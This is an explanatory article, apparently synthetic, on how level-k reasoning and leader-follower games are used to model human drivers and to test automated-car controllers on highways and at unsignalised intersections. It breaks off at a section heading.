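# Level-k reasoning as a model of drivers at unsignalised intersections and on highways

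## Level-k reasoning and leader-follower games

Level-k reasoning is a model of how people choose when the result also depends on what others choose. It comes from behavioural game theory, a branch of economics that tests theories of strategy against people's behaviour in experiments. A level-0 player follows a simple rule that ignores how others will act or react. A player at any higher level k believes that everyone else reasons at level k−1, and so chooses the best action given that belief.

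Since 2016 engineers have used the model to simulate human drivers and to plan the moves of automated cars, mainly on multi-lane highways and at unsignalised intersections, or junctions without traffic lights (four-way crossings, T-junctions, roundabouts). Much of this work comes from the University of Michigan and Bilkent University in Ankara, and it began with the problem of testing automated cars. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation*, Li, Oyler and colleagues (2016) cite an estimate that automated cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that they are as reliable as human drivers. Simulation can replace some of that testing, but only if the simulated drivers respond to one another roughly as people do. Simulating level-k drivers also takes little computation, and Li and colleagues ran up to 30 cars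 at once.

In *Towards a Systematic Computational Framework for Modeling Multi-Agent Decision-Making at Micro Level* (2020), Dai, Xu and colleagues at the Ford Motor Company found it unclear whether level-k reasoning could plan a car's detailed path or prevent occasional accidents. They also described it as a repeated form of an older model, the leader-follower game. Whether that description is right depends on what each kind of player expects the other to do.

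### Why driving is a game

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each player's reward depends on the choices of all the players. The Michigan dissertation *Game-Theoretic and Set-Based Methods for Safe Autonomous Vehicles on Shared Roads* (Li, 2021), by the 2016 paper's first author, gives the example of two cars approaching an intersection. If both hold their speed, they will collide, so at least one has to slow down or change lanes for the other to pass safely. Neither driver can choose the right move without predicting what the other will do.

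Engineers give each driver a reward function, a formula that scores an outcome, for example by subtracting a lot for a collision and adding a little for speed. R(a, b) is the reward a driver gets from action a when the other driver does b. A best response to b is the action a that maximises R(a, b). A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans in which each player's plan is a best response to the others' plans, so no player gains by changing its own plan alone.

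Reaching equilibrium by thought alone is hard, because each player must correctly predict others who are also predicting them. In *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey of the laboratory work, Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012) accept equilibrium as a good forecast where players have learned from many similar games, but doubt it where there are few precedents. They cite the lorry signs that read "If you can't see my mirrors, I can't see you" to show that people sometimes need reminding that the other party's view matters at all. Driving falls between the two conditions, since most drivers have years of practice with crossings in general but none with the particular stranger approaching from the right.

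A leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, removes the circle of mutual prediction by putting the players in order. The leader moves first, knowing that the follower will see the move and respond to it. The solution runs backwards. For every action a open to the leader, find the follower's best response, and call it b*(a). The leader then picks the action that maximises

R(a, b*(a)).

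A leader-follower game in traffic needs a rule for deciding which car is the leader. In Li's dissertation, the car with the right of way is the leader and the car that should yield is the follower.

Level-k reasoning leaves the players unordered and gives them different depths of thought instead. Once level 0 has a rule, the action of a level-k player, for k = 1, 2 and so on, is the a that maximises

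R(a, aₖ₋₁),

where aₖ₋₁ is what the other player would do at level k−1. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and the calculation climbs one rung at a time. With more than two players, a level-k player takes all the others to be at level k−1.

A driver makes a series of moves, so the driving version extends the formula over time. In Tian, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control*, a level-k car looks N steps ahead and chooses the sequence of actions u₀, u₁, …, uₙ₋₁ (with n standing for N) that maximises

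Σ λᵗ R(sₜ, uₜ, vₜ), summed over t = 0, …, N−1.

Here sₜ is the predicted state of the traffic at step t (positions, speeds and headings), vₜ is what the other cars would do at that step if they were at level k−1, and λ (0 < λ ≤ 1) is the discount factor for later rewards. The car carries out only u₀, then observes the traffic again and makes a new plan. Engineers call this receding-horizon planning.

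The modeller chooses how a level-0 driver behaves, and the formula then determines every higher level. Driving studies have made opposite choices for level 0. In the highway model of Li and colleagues, the level-0 driver is cautious. It brakes when the gap to the car ahead is closing or already short, otherwise holds its speed, and never changes lanes. In the intersection model of Tian and colleagues, a level-0 car plans as though all other cars were standing still, so it is pushy and behaves as if everyone will give way.

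A close relative of level-k reasoning changes the belief and keeps the rest. In a cognitive hierarchy, the model that Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, proposed, a level-k player best-responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. If f(h) is the true share of level-h players, a level-k player believes that level h makes up

f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)]

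of the others, for every h below k. Players get the proportions of shallower thinkers right and overlook anyone as deep as themselves or deeper. For the shares, Camerer and colleagues use a Poisson distribution, f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!, which has a single number to estimate, the average level τ. Levels 0 and 1 act alike in both models. From level 2 upwards they can part.

### What people did in the laboratory

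Rosemarie Nagel ran the classic experiment, a guessing game, in 1995. Groups of 15 to 18 people each named a number from 0 to 100, and the prize went to whoever came closest to a fixed multiple of the group's average, such as two-thirds. The only Nash equilibrium of the two-thirds version is for everyone to say zero, because whatever average people expect, they should guess below it. Level-k players stop before they reach zero. Random guesses average 50, so a level-1 player says 33, a level-2 player 22 and a level-3 player 15. Crawford and colleagues report that guesses bunched at such points, and that the bunches shifted when the experimenters changed the multiple. Players who aimed at the equilibrium but made errors would not have produced that pattern.

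Camerer and colleagues collected 24 sets of data from guessing games. Where the equilibrium was zero, the average guess ranged from 19 among game theorists to 54 among community-college students playing in pairs, with German students at 37. Across 60 other games, including matrix games and market-entry games, their median estimate of τ was 1.55, with half the estimates between 0.98 and 2.21, so they advise using 1.5 when nothing better is known. Two of their findings matter for traffic. The estimated depth of thinking about doubled when the stakes rose from one dollar a round to four, and a group's average guess moved towards zero when it played the guessing game repeatedly. Level-k reasoning works best as a model of first encounters, so it is less suited to experienced drivers at familiar junctions.

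Estimates of how many people reason at each level depend on which types the analyst includes. Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson had each participant play 10 or 12 small matrix games, then sorted people by the rule that best fitted their choices. In their 1994 study, as summarised by Crawford and colleagues, 35 of 40 participants clearly fitted a single type: 18 were at level 2, nine played the equilibrium with some noise, and eight were at level 1. A year later, with new data from a similar design, they added a "worldly" type that responds to an estimated mixture of level-1 and equilibrium players. Of the 38 people they could then classify, 17 were worldly, nine were at level 1, six were at level 0, five were noisy equilibrium players, and only one was at level 2. Crawford and colleagues suspect that the worldly type fits too easily because it is defined using numbers estimated from the same data.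 The 1994 count also agrees better with other experiments.

A later design avoided much of this difficulty. Costa-Gomes and Crawford, in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, gave each person 16 games in which the two players had different limits and different targets, so that each type of reasoning predicted a different series of guesses. In one game the first player may guess from 300 to 500 and aims at 0.7 times the partner's guess, while the partner may guess from 100 to 900 and aims at 1.5 times the first player's. A level-1 first player expects the partner to guess 500, the middle of the partner's range, and so guesses 350. A level-2 first player expects a level-1 partner to guess 1.5 × 400 = 600, and so guesses 420. The equilibrium guess is 500. Few people would match such predictions by luck in game after game, yet 43 of the 88 participants came within half a unit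 of one type's guesses in at least seven of the 16 games: 20 at level 1, 12 at level 2, three at level 3 and eight at equilibrium. This is strong evidence that some people do think this way, but it is less informative about the rest. After a further check, Costa-Gomes and Crawford left 33 of the 88 without a type.

Crawford and colleagues find that when analysts allow properly for mistakes, the estimated share of real level-0 players is usually zero or small. Level 0 is mostly what level-1 players assume about everyone else. By contrast, a Poisson hierarchy with an average level of 1.5 puts 22% of actual people at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 25% at level 2.

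The shares used in the road simulators lie between these figures. Li and colleagues filled their test highway with 10% level-0, 60% level-1 and 30% level-2 drivers, and stopped at level 2 because people at level 3 are rare in experiments. They based the percentages on *Comparing Models of Strategic Thinking* (Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Iriberri, 2009), which reanalyses coordination games, where players do well by matching one another's choices. It finds that level-k and cognitive hierarchy models usually fit players' first choices better than quantal response equilibrium, a rival model in which people choose better actions more often but can still make mistakes. None of the experiments involved driving, where each driver sees whether the other car slows down. In the matrix and two-person guessing experiments, participants chose from tables or number ranges, with an anonymous partner and without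 learning what the partner had done.

It is also unsafe to assume that a person keeps the same level from task to task. Georganas, Healy and Weber had the same people play two families of games to see whether their levels, or at least their ranking by level, stayed the same. According to the summary by Crawford and colleagues, individual levels were only moderately correlated across the games. In *Robustness of Level-k Reasoning in Generalized Beauty Contest Games*, Shapiro, Shi and Zillante (2009) found that the model's predictive power varied considerably as they changed how much players gained from coordinating and who knew what. Levels may not even describe people's beliefs. In an experiment by Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker, most people said they expected their partners to behave in ways that fitted a level-2 player's beliefs, but then mostly made the choices of a level-1 player. For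 traffic, the laboratory evidence supports the general idea that people reason to shallow and unequal depths, but not any particular percentage of drivers at each level.

### Two cars, Go or Yield

An example with invented numbers shows how these beliefs affect driving. Two cars reach a crossing at the same time, and each driver chooses once, without seeing the other's choice.

| Own choice | The other goes | The other yields |
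|---|---|---|
| Go | −100 (collision) | 1 |
| Yield | 0 | −1 (deadlock) |

Suppose a driver thinks the other will go with probability p. Going is then worth −100p + (1 − p), or 1 − 101p, and yielding is worth −(1 − p), or p − 1. Going is better only if p is below 1/51, just under 2%. A collision is so much worse than a delay that a driver needs to be nearly certain that the other will yield before moving off.

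If a level-0 driver always goes, a level-1 driver is sure that the other car will go and therefore yields. A level-2 driver, sure that the other will yield, goes. A level-3 driver yields again, and the decision continues to alternate with each level. Two level-1 drivers who meet are deadlocked, each waiting for the other, and if nothing changes they will make the same decision when they reason again a second later. Two level-2 drivers collide because each reasons correctly from the false belief that the other will yield.

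With the shares from the highway simulator (10% level 0, 60% level 1 and 30% level 2), the 40% of drivers at levels 0 and 2 go, and the 60% at level 1 yield. Random pairs therefore collide in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of meetings, deadlock in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, and pass without trouble in the remaining 48%. If level 0 yields instead, level 1 goes and level 2 yields, so 60% of drivers go. Collisions then rise to 36% and deadlocks fall to 16%. Changing the level-0 rule, which the theory leaves open, thus more than doubles collisions even though the drivers' levels and rewards stay the same.

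The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes and the other yields, but the game gives no basis for choosing between them. In the third, each driver goes with probability 1/51, which makes the other indifferent between going and yielding. Collisions then occur in only about 0.04% of meetings, but about 96% end in deadlock, and in less than 4% one driver goes while the other yields.

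Level-k drivers pass far more often because they differ from one another, and a similar effect appears in laboratory market-entry games. In these games, people decide simultaneously whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. The number who enter is close to the number the market can hold, a result that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman said "looks like magic". Crawford and colleagues note that players coordinate better than they would in the symmetric equilibrium, where everyone follows the same strategy. Unequal levels explain this, since some people stay out while others anticipate the gap and fill it. A surplus entrant in these experiments loses only a little money, but a surplus driver at the crossing causes a crash, and the average reward per driver is −16.1 with the level-k mixture, compared with −0.98 in the symmetric equilibrium.

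A cognitive hierarchy changes what a level-2 driver does. In the Poisson version with an average level of 1.5, and with level 0 going as before, the shares of levels 0 and 1 are in the ratio 1 to 1.5. A level-2 driver therefore gives 40% weight to meeting a level-0 driver and 60% to meeting a level-1 driver. Going is worth 0.4 × (−100) + 0.6 × 1 = −39.4 and yielding is worth −0.6, so the level-2 driver yields. Drivers at higher levels also yield, because they all give at least 22% weight to meeting a level-0 driver, and 2% would be enough to make them yield.

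| How drivers choose | Collide | Deadlock | Pass | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-k, shares 10/60/30 | 16% | 36% | 48% | −16.1 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, same shares | 1% | 81% | 18% | −1.7 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, Poisson, average 1.5 | 5% | 60% | 35% | −5.4 |
| Symmetric Nash equilibrium | 0.04% | 96% | 4% | −0.98 |
| Leader-follower, roles agreed | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.5 |

The first two rows have the same mix of drivers and differ only in whether level-2 drivers account for level-0 drivers. Accounting for them reduces collisions from 16% to 1%. Camerer and colleagues made a related criticism of the pure level-k rule. In their entry game, it produces cycles in which even levels enter exactly where odd levels stay out. A player's beliefs also move further from the truth as k rises, whereas in a cognitive hierarchy they move closer to it.

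The evidence on which belief people hold is mixed. In *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions*, Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona (2017) had one set of participants predict the play of another. People often expected a few naive players along with others who best-respond to the naive ones, which favours the hierarchy. The survey by Crawford and colleagues leans towards level-k. They knew of no study that had clearly separated the two models by people's decisions, but records of which payoffs people looked up in the two-person guessing games fitted the simpler level-k search better. At the crossing, the hierarchy's level-2 driver is bolder if real level-0 drivers hardly exist. If there were fewer than one of them for every 50 level-1 drivers, that level-2 driver would go, as in the level-k model, and the two models would agree up to that level.

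### Is level-k a repeated leader-follower game?

In the leader-follower version of the crossing, the leader considers how the follower would respond to each move. If the leader goes, the follower does best to yield, getting 0 instead of −100, and the leader gets 1. If the leader yields, the follower goes and the leader gets 0. The leader therefore goes and the follower yields. This avoids a collision as long as both drivers agree on who leads, but if each believes they are the leader, they collide.

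Dai and colleagues, summarising earlier work, describe level-k reasoning as an extension of this idea, "iterating the leader-follower sequence k times". The description has some merit, since a level-1 player responds to level 0 much as a follower responds to a leader, a level-2 player responds to level 1 in the same way, and so on. Camerer and colleagues saw the resemblance in their own model and called play in it "pseudo-sequential", because players at higher levels act as if they had watched the others move first, although all move at once.

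Each step of level-k reasoning, however, repeats only the follower's part of the game, which is to respond to a fixed action. A level-k player maximises R(a, aₖ₋₁), where the other driver's action aₖ₋₁ is fixed, whereas a leader maximises R(a, b*(a)), where the other driver's action depends on the leader's own. At the crossing, a level-2 driver and a leader both go, but for different reasons. The leader goes because this will make the other driver yield, while the level-2 driver expects the other to yield anyway. A level-3 driver yields, but a leader would go regardless of the number of reasoning steps.

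When players choose from a continuous range, repeated best responses don't lead to the leader-follower solution. In a textbook example, two firms with no costs choose quantities q₁ and q₂ and sell at a price of 1 − q₁ − q₂. The best response to a rival's quantity q is (1 − q)/2. A leader who anticipates this response produces 1/2, and the follower produces 1/4. If level 0 produces the leader's quantity, level 1 produces 1/4, level 2 produces 3/8, and level 3 produces 5/16. The sequence converges to 1/3, the Nash equilibrium of the game with simultaneous moves, and never returns to the leader's 1/2.

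*A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game* (Carvalho and Santos-Pinto, 2013) reaches a compatible result in a richer setting, a two-firm market where each firm also chooses when to commit. When the average depth of thinking is in the range that experiments support, the cognitive hierarchy model rules out the leader-follower equilibria. Some first movers commit to more than the simultaneous-move quantity, but to less than a true leader would. This theorem is about firms in a cognitive hierarchy, not cars at level k, but it counts against treating either level-k reasoning or leader-follower play as a deeper version of the other.

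The label "leader-follower" also covers more than one calculation in traffic research. Li and colleagues tested an automated car that plays leader to the two cars behind it. It picks the action with the least bad worst case over everything those two cars might do, without assuming they will play their best responses. At the invented crossing, such a leader would compare worst cases of −100 and −1 and yield. Comparisons between level-k and leader-follower driving therefore depend on which calculation the leader uses.

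They also depend on how the engineers computed level k. In the intersection model of Tian and colleagues, a level-2 car first works out what each other car would do at level 1. Those level-1 plans respond to what the level-2 car would have done at level 0, not to the moves it is now considering. Within the plan, edging forward to see whether the other car gives way therefore cannot affect the other car, so it has no value as a signal. After every step, all the cars observe each other and plan again, so the level-2 car can adapt if the other driver has braked, even though it did not plan to cause that response.

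Li and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, or trial and error from rewards, to produce their highway drivers above level 0. Each level is a policy, a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every situation a driver can observe. To train a level-k policy, they put one learning car among cars that all follow the level-(k−1) policy, observing and acting again at every step. If the learner pulls in close ahead of a level-0 car and the gap is closing, the level-0 rule makes that car brake on the next step, and the consequences of the braking count in the learner's score. In the formal account in Li's dissertation, the learner aims to maximise its average reward over a long run in this traffic. A driver trained this way can learn to exploit its influence on others' later moves, even though nobody programmed it to reason about that influence.

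This makes a trained level-k driver more like a leader, but differences remain. All cars move at once within each step, which lasts one second in the dissertation's simulations, so the response always comes late. The responding cars follow a rule fixed in advance, and a level-0 car brakes by reflex, whereas a proper follower works out its best reply to the leader's move. The learner also sees little of its own effect. It observes the car ahead in its lane and the nearest cars ahead and behind in the lanes on either side, but not the car directly behind, which it has just forced to brake.

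## The Michigan and Bilkent simulator of a three-lane highway

### From pilots to drivers

The method used to model the highway drivers came from aviation. Airliners carry a system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision and advises them how to avoid it, but pilots often deviate from the advice. *Modeling Cyber-Physical Human Systems*, a review of this line of work by Albaba and Yildiz (2019), cites a finding that only 13% of pilots' reactions matched the system's pilot model.

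In *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters*, Lee and Wolpert (2011) proposed a better pilot model called a "semi network-form game", a diagram that links the uncertain quantities in an encounter, such as the instrument readings, the system's advice and the pilots' moves. The modeller sets the probabilities for the machines and the physics but gives each person a reward function, and level-k reasoning then determines what the people do. The pilots only approximate a best response. Each one draws a few candidate moves at random, estimates the value of each from a random sample of what might follow, and picks the one with the highest estimate. Lee and Wolpert claimed that this procedure predicts the overall outcome of interactions well, not that people think this way.

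In *Predicting Pilot Behavior in Medium Scale Scenarios*, Yildiz, Agogino and Brat combined game theory with reinforcement learning so that simulated pilots could make long series of decisions. Their model handled 50 players, and a later one 180. By then the researchers had dropped the network diagrams but kept level-k reasoning and reinforcement learning. Yildiray Yildiz worked at NASA's Ames Research Center until 2014, and then at Bilkent applied the method to roads with the Michigan group.

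Oyler, Yildiz and colleagues presented the first road version at the American Control Conference in July 2016. Li, Oyler and colleagues wrote in a conference paper that December, *Hierarchical Reasoning Game Theory Based Approach for Evaluation and Testing*, that this earlier work introduced the learning method and showed that a driver's level affects both safety and the number of lane changes. Li and colleagues gave the fullest account in a study that appeared as a preprint in August 2016 and later as a journal article.

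Few existing traffic models suited the testing of automated cars. Girard's 2019 lecture slides, *Game theoretic simulation for verification and validation of autonomous vehicles*, describe a gap between models that follow a handful of individual cars and models that treat thousands of cars as a flow. The Michigan group aimed at the range in between, with 10 to 50 cars. The hard cases are in dense but moving traffic, because drivers on a nearly empty road hardly affect one another and drivers at a standstill have little to decide. A common shortcut, as Albaba and Yildiz point out, was to let one car make decisions and move all the others by fixed rules, so an automated car under test never met a driver who was also deciding what to do.

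### What the simulated driver sees and wants

All cars travel in the same direction on three lanes, at between 62 and 98 km/h. A driver keeps track of up to five neighbouring cars, but not the one directly behind it. For each, it knows whether the distance is "close" (up to 21 metres), "nominal" (21 to 42 metres) or "far", and whether the other car is approaching, keeping its distance or moving away. With the driver's own lane, that makes eleven observations with three possible values each, or 3¹¹ = 177,147 combinations. Li and colleagues deliberately made the categories coarse because people can only judge distances roughly. The driver cannot see cars more than 63 metres away, and it treats an empty position as if it held a car that is far away and moving away.

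The 21-metre limit is the shortest distance at which a driver can still brake in time for a car ahead when the difference in speed is at its maximum of 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second. In one-second steps, the gap shrinks by 10 metres in the first step and, with hard braking at 5 m/s², by another 5 metres in the second. The remaining 6 metres are the length of the rectangle that the simulator draws around each car. The limit does not protect a driver from a car that cuts in closer than 21 metres.

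The eleven observations do not include the driver's own speed or how fast a gap is closing. They also do not show whether a neighbouring car has begun to change lanes, so a car moving into the driver's lane becomes the "car ahead" only once it enters that lane.

At each step the driver takes one of seven actions: hold speed and lane, accelerate or brake gently (2.5 m/s²), accelerate or brake hard (5 m/s²), or change lanes to the left or right. A lane change takes two seconds at constant forward speed, and the driver cannot abandon it halfway. The reward for each step is

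R = 10,000c + 5v + h + e.

- c is −1 if another car enters the driver's safe zone, a rectangle of 6 by 2 metres, and 0 otherwise.
- v is the driver's speed above or below 80 km/h, in units of 2.5 metres per second, so it runs from −2 to 2.
- h is −1, 0 or 1 when the car ahead is close, nominal or far.
- e is 0 for holding speed and lane, −5 for hard braking or hard acceleration, and −1 for anything else.

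A driver cruising at 98 km/h on a clear road therefore earns 10 + 1 = 11 points per step, or 2,200 in a run of 200 one-second steps. A single safe-zone violation loses more points than four such runs earn, so drivers avoid violations above all. Speed dominates the smaller terms. An extra 9 km/h adds five points a step, while dropping back from "close" to "far" adds two, so drivers otherwise prefer going faster to leaving more space.

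Li and colleagues also forbade drivers from moving into a lane where another car was alongside, or was both close and approaching. They found that such rules eliminated clearly bad manoeuvres better than penalties did, and sped up learning. But the rules depend only on cars in the neighbouring lane, so they don't prevent cars in the two outer lanes from moving into the middle lane at the same moment.

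The cautious level-0 driver responds only to the car ahead. It brakes hard if that car is close and approaching, and gently if the car is at a nominal distance and approaching, or close but at a steady distance. It never accelerates, so once it has slowed down it stays slow, even when the road ahead clears.

### How one level learns from the level below

Before training, drivers above level 0 choose each of the seven actions with equal probability, about 14.3%, whatever they observe. Training then repeats four steps.

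1. The simulator places the learner among a random number of other cars, from none to nearly a full road, and gives every other car the policy of the level below.
2. The learner drives. At each step it observes, picks an action at random according to its current probabilities, and collects the reward. The run ends early if another car enters its safe zone.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the recent average. It credits the difference to the observation and action that led to it, with some credit for earlier ones as well. This gives an estimated value V(m) for each observation m, and a value Q(m, a) for taking action a after observing m.
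4. If the best action for an observation has a higher value than the observation itself, the algorithm adds 0.01 to that action's probability and rescales all seven so that they again sum to one. The first such adjustment raises the favoured action from 14.3% to 15.1%.

Training stops when the average reward levels off. Li and colleagues used an algorithm by Tommi Jaakkola and colleagues because it suits learners that observe only part of the situation. The algorithm converges at least to a local maximum of the average reward, meaning it finds a policy that small changes cannot improve, though a very different policy might do better.

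The first round of training produces the level-1 driver. In the second round, the engineers freeze that policy and use it for all the surrounding cars while training the level-2 driver, the highest level they trained. Only one car learns at a time, however many are on the road, which limits the computation needed. By contrast, a leader-follower game becomes hard to solve with more than three players, especially if each makes a series of moves.

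Some of the 177,147 combinations hardly ever occur in training, so the learner has no reliable policy for them. For these, Li and colleagues substituted the level-0 rule as a cautious default. As a result, a level-1 or level-2 driver in one of these situations can only brake or carry on, and cannot change lanes to avoid a hazard even when that would be better.

In sample runs, a level-1 driver coming up behind a slower car brakes, moves left, finds another slow car there and follows it. In one scene, a level-2 driver has a clear lane and a car slightly ahead in the next one. It holds its speed in case that car moves into its lane, whereas a level-1 driver would accelerate because it was trained in traffic that never changes lanes.

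### Which level is safest?

Li and colleagues tested each trained driver in 10,000 runs of 200 seconds for every number of cars on the road. The violation rate is the percentage of runs in which another car entered the test car's safe zone. Level-2 drivers among level-1 cars had higher rates than level-1 drivers among level-0 cars. The surrounding traffic also differed, since level-0 cars stay in their lanes and are easy to predict, while level-1 cars weave around one another. The higher rates therefore do not show that deeper reasoning makes a driver less safe.

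In the journal article, Li and colleagues add a fairer comparison by putting all three kinds of driver in the same traffic. They made 10% of the drivers level-0, 60% level-1 and 30% level-2, a mix taken from laboratory games. Level-0 drivers had the fewest violations and level-1 drivers the most. Li and colleagues suggest that level-2 drivers cope better with unfamiliar traffic than level-1 drivers because they trained in more complicated traffic. The mix may also explain the result. Level-2 drivers expect everyone else to be at level 1, which is true of 60% of these cars, whereas level-1 drivers expect everyone else to be at level 0, which is true of only 10%.

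The level-0 driver succeeds for a simpler reason. It never overtakes, so it avoids most of the risky manoeuvres. Judging automated cars only by their violations would therefore favour a car that stays behind the slowest traffic, so Li and colleagues also measured average speed in their tests.

### Two automated cars in level-k traffic

The simulator's main purpose was to test other people's designs for controllers, which choose an automated car's manoeuvres. Li and colleagues adapted two existing kinds of controller and placed each in the mixed traffic.

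The leader-follower controller is the one described earlier, which plays leader to the two cars behind it and picks the move with the best worst case. It scores a move by

U = min(A, 63) + (B − sT − 6),

where A is the distance in metres to the car ahead, B the distance to the car behind, s the speed at which the car behind is catching up, and T how far ahead in time the controller looks. The score favours lanes with open road and discourages cutting in front of faster cars. The game exists only inside its own calculation, and the two "followers" in the simulator keep to their level-k policies.

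The decision-tree controller looks two moves ahead. With seven actions at each move, it compares 7 × 7 = 49 plans, scoring them with the same reward function that trained the level-k drivers. It carries out the first move of the best plan, then plans again. When scoring plans, it assumes that every other car will hold its speed and lane regardless of what the controller does. This makes it a kind of level-1 driver, since it best-responds to level-0 drivers who follow that fixed rule.

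With either controller, the automated car accelerates when no other car is within 42 metres in the area it monitors. It plans when another car comes within that distance, but switches to the level-0 braking rule when a car is inside a smaller area 21 metres long. Both automated cars therefore behave the same way in the closest encounters.

Neither controller had any violations among level-0 cars, but both had many in the mixed traffic. Li and colleagues present most of these results as curves and give only two rates as numbers, both for the decision tree with 20 cars on the road. The rate was 31.8% with the original settings and 27.5% after tuning. The curves for both controllers rise with the number of cars, peak and then fall. On a sparse road there are few cars to meet, and on a nearly full one all the cars are slow and rarely change lanes.

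Two kinds of lane change account for many of the violations. In one, the automated car pulls out to the left to overtake just as the car ahead does the same. Both end up in the left lane with the gap still closing, and the automated car cannot brake in time. In the other, the automated car moves into the middle lane from the right while another car moves into it from the left.

Both situations expose the decision tree's assumption that other cars will stay in their lanes. They also expose a limit of the simulator, in which every lane change must run its full two seconds, whereas real drivers can see a car begin to drift across and steer back. Human drivers do get into trouble in these ways, as Li and colleagues point out, so the scenes are useful test cases even if the simulator produces them too often.

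The comparison between the controllers is less certain. In the journal article, the decision tree was safer and faster than the leader-follower controller, though it needed more computing time. In the conference paper, Li and colleagues had found the leader-follower controller safer. The two studies used the same 10/60/30 mix of levels, but many other details differed.

| | Conference paper | Journal article |
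|---|---|---|
| Driver's actions | 5, no hard braking | 7, with hard braking |
| Duration of a lane change | 3 seconds | 2 seconds |
| "Close" means | up to 30 m | up to 21 m |
| Plans in the decision tree | 25 | 49 |
| How the tree scores a plan | distance to the car ahead | full reward function |
| Runs per number of cars | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Safer controller | leader-follower | decision tree |

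The conference paper attributes the leader-follower controller's success to its treating two other cars as decision-makers, whereas the decision tree treats none that way. This cannot fully explain the result, which reversed in the journal article even though the controllers still differed in this respect. Between the two versions, the decision tree gained a better method of scoring its plans, and both controllers gained hard braking. The tests therefore rank two particular programs but do not show whether leader-follower planning is safer than a decision tree.

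### Tuning a controller

Li and colleagues then used the simulator to tune two settings of the decision tree whose effects are hard to guess: the weight on the first of the two planned moves relative to the second, and the distance at which the car stops planning and follows the braking rule. The original settings were a weight of 2 and a distance of 21 metres. With safety as the only aim, the best pair was a weight of 2.5 and a distance of 23 metres, which cut the violation rate from 31.8% to 27.5%, or by about one-seventh. If each rate comes from 10,000 runs, as in the earlier tests, its sampling error is about half a percentage point, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

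They also tried objectives that balance safety against speed. With 70% of the weight on the violation rate and 30% on speed, one extra km/h makes up for about 1.2 more violations per hundred runs, and with a 60/40 split it makes up for about 1.9. An engineer who uses the simulator this way has to decide how much danger a faster journey is worth, and the result can be no better than the simulator's measure of danger. *Game Theory-Based Traffic Modeling for Calibration of Automated Driving Algorithms*, a later book chapter by Li, Zhang and colleagues, applies the same approach to a rule-based highway controller.

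### What a violation rate measures

If every violation were a crash, a violation rate of 27.5% per run would be far too high for a car on a real road, and far above the rate for human drivers. At a constant risk, it means about one violation every ten minutes, or every 14 kilometres at 80 km/h.

Part of the explanation is that the simulator counts a violation whenever the safe zones around two cars, rectangles of 6 by 2 metres, overlap. A family car is perhaps 4.7 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, so two such cars in the same lane could be more than a metre apart when their safe zones first touch. Side by side, they would be only about 20 centimetres apart. The count therefore does not separate crashes from close calls. The terms "violation" and "collision" do not mark the difference either, because in the conference paper Li and colleagues used rectangles of the same size for the cars themselves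 and called every overlap a collision. The rate also does not measure how hard the cars would hit each other or who was at fault, and a violation counts against the test car even if another driver caused it.

The simulated drivers also make different mistakes from real ones. Girard cites British figures in which failing to look properly was a factor in 41% of collisions, and misjudging another road user's path or speed was a factor in 22%. Level-k drivers often misjudge others because their beliefs about them are wrong, but they never look at a phone or forget to check a mirror. The simulator may therefore exaggerate one cause of crashes and leave out a more common one, and the two errors need not cancel out.

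More runs do not solve this problem. Li and colleagues could simulate 200 seconds of traffic with up to 30 cars in tens to hundreds of milliseconds on a desktop computer. At a tenth of a second per run, one such machine could cover the 275 million miles of the reliability estimate in about four months. The resulting violation rate would be very precise, but it would apply only to simulated traffic.

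The simulator gives better evidence when the traffic stays the same and only the controller changes. Errors in the simulated drivers then affect every controller being compared, although they can still favour one. For example, the level-k drivers had much lower violation rates than either automated controller, but they had trained among cars like those in the test, while the automated controllers came from research that used simpler traffic. Their poor results show that a design can look perfect among cars that keep to their lanes and fail when other cars overtake, but they don't show that a level-k policy would drive more safely on a real motorway.

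One result has some outside support. Li and colleagues note that violations rise and then fall as traffic gets denser, the same pattern seen in crash statistics from real roads. This is weak evidence for level-k reasoning in particular, since almost any model in which drivers change lanes less often in heavy traffic could produce the same curve. Li and colleagues also wrote that it is very difficult in general to reach conclusions about the validity of driver models, and they left a fuller check against recorded traffic to later work.

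## Unsignalised intersections with drivers of fixed levels

On the simulated highway, all the cars travel the same way, and a driver can avoid most trouble by staying in lane. At an unsignalised intersection, the paths cross, so one driver has to go first. Tian and colleagues cite American figures in which almost 40% of traffic accidents are related to intersections, and almost 70% of the deaths in those accidents happen at intersections without signals.

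The Michigan and Bilkent group started with two cars at a four-way crossing. In *Game Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Interactions at Unsignalized Intersections* (2018), Li, Kolmanovsky and colleagues modelled both drivers as making a series of moves, then used the model to design a controller for an automated car. Their level-0 driver plans as though the other car were standing still, so a level-1 driver gives way and a level-2 driver goes first.

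In Girard's lecture slides, level 1 against level 0 and level 2 against level 1 both worked, because the higher-level driver was right about the other's level. Two level-0 drivers failed to get through, and so did two level-2 drivers. Two level-1 drivers both gave way at first and then reached an agreement. Two such drivers are stuck in the one-shot Go/Yield example, but cars that watch each other and replan several times a second have many chances to break the tie. A small difference in position or speed may be enough to let one of them go.

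Later in 2018 the group moved the two-car model to a roundabout in *Adaptive Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicle Control at Roundabouts* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2018). They kept only two types of driver, conservative (level 1) and aggressive (level 2), because level-0 and level-2 drivers had behaved so much alike at the crossing. The 2019 model extends the method to more than two cars and adds T-junctions. Engineers can also use it to join junctions into a road network, which Tian and colleagues illustrate with 15 intersections and 30 cars.

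### Planning one second ahead

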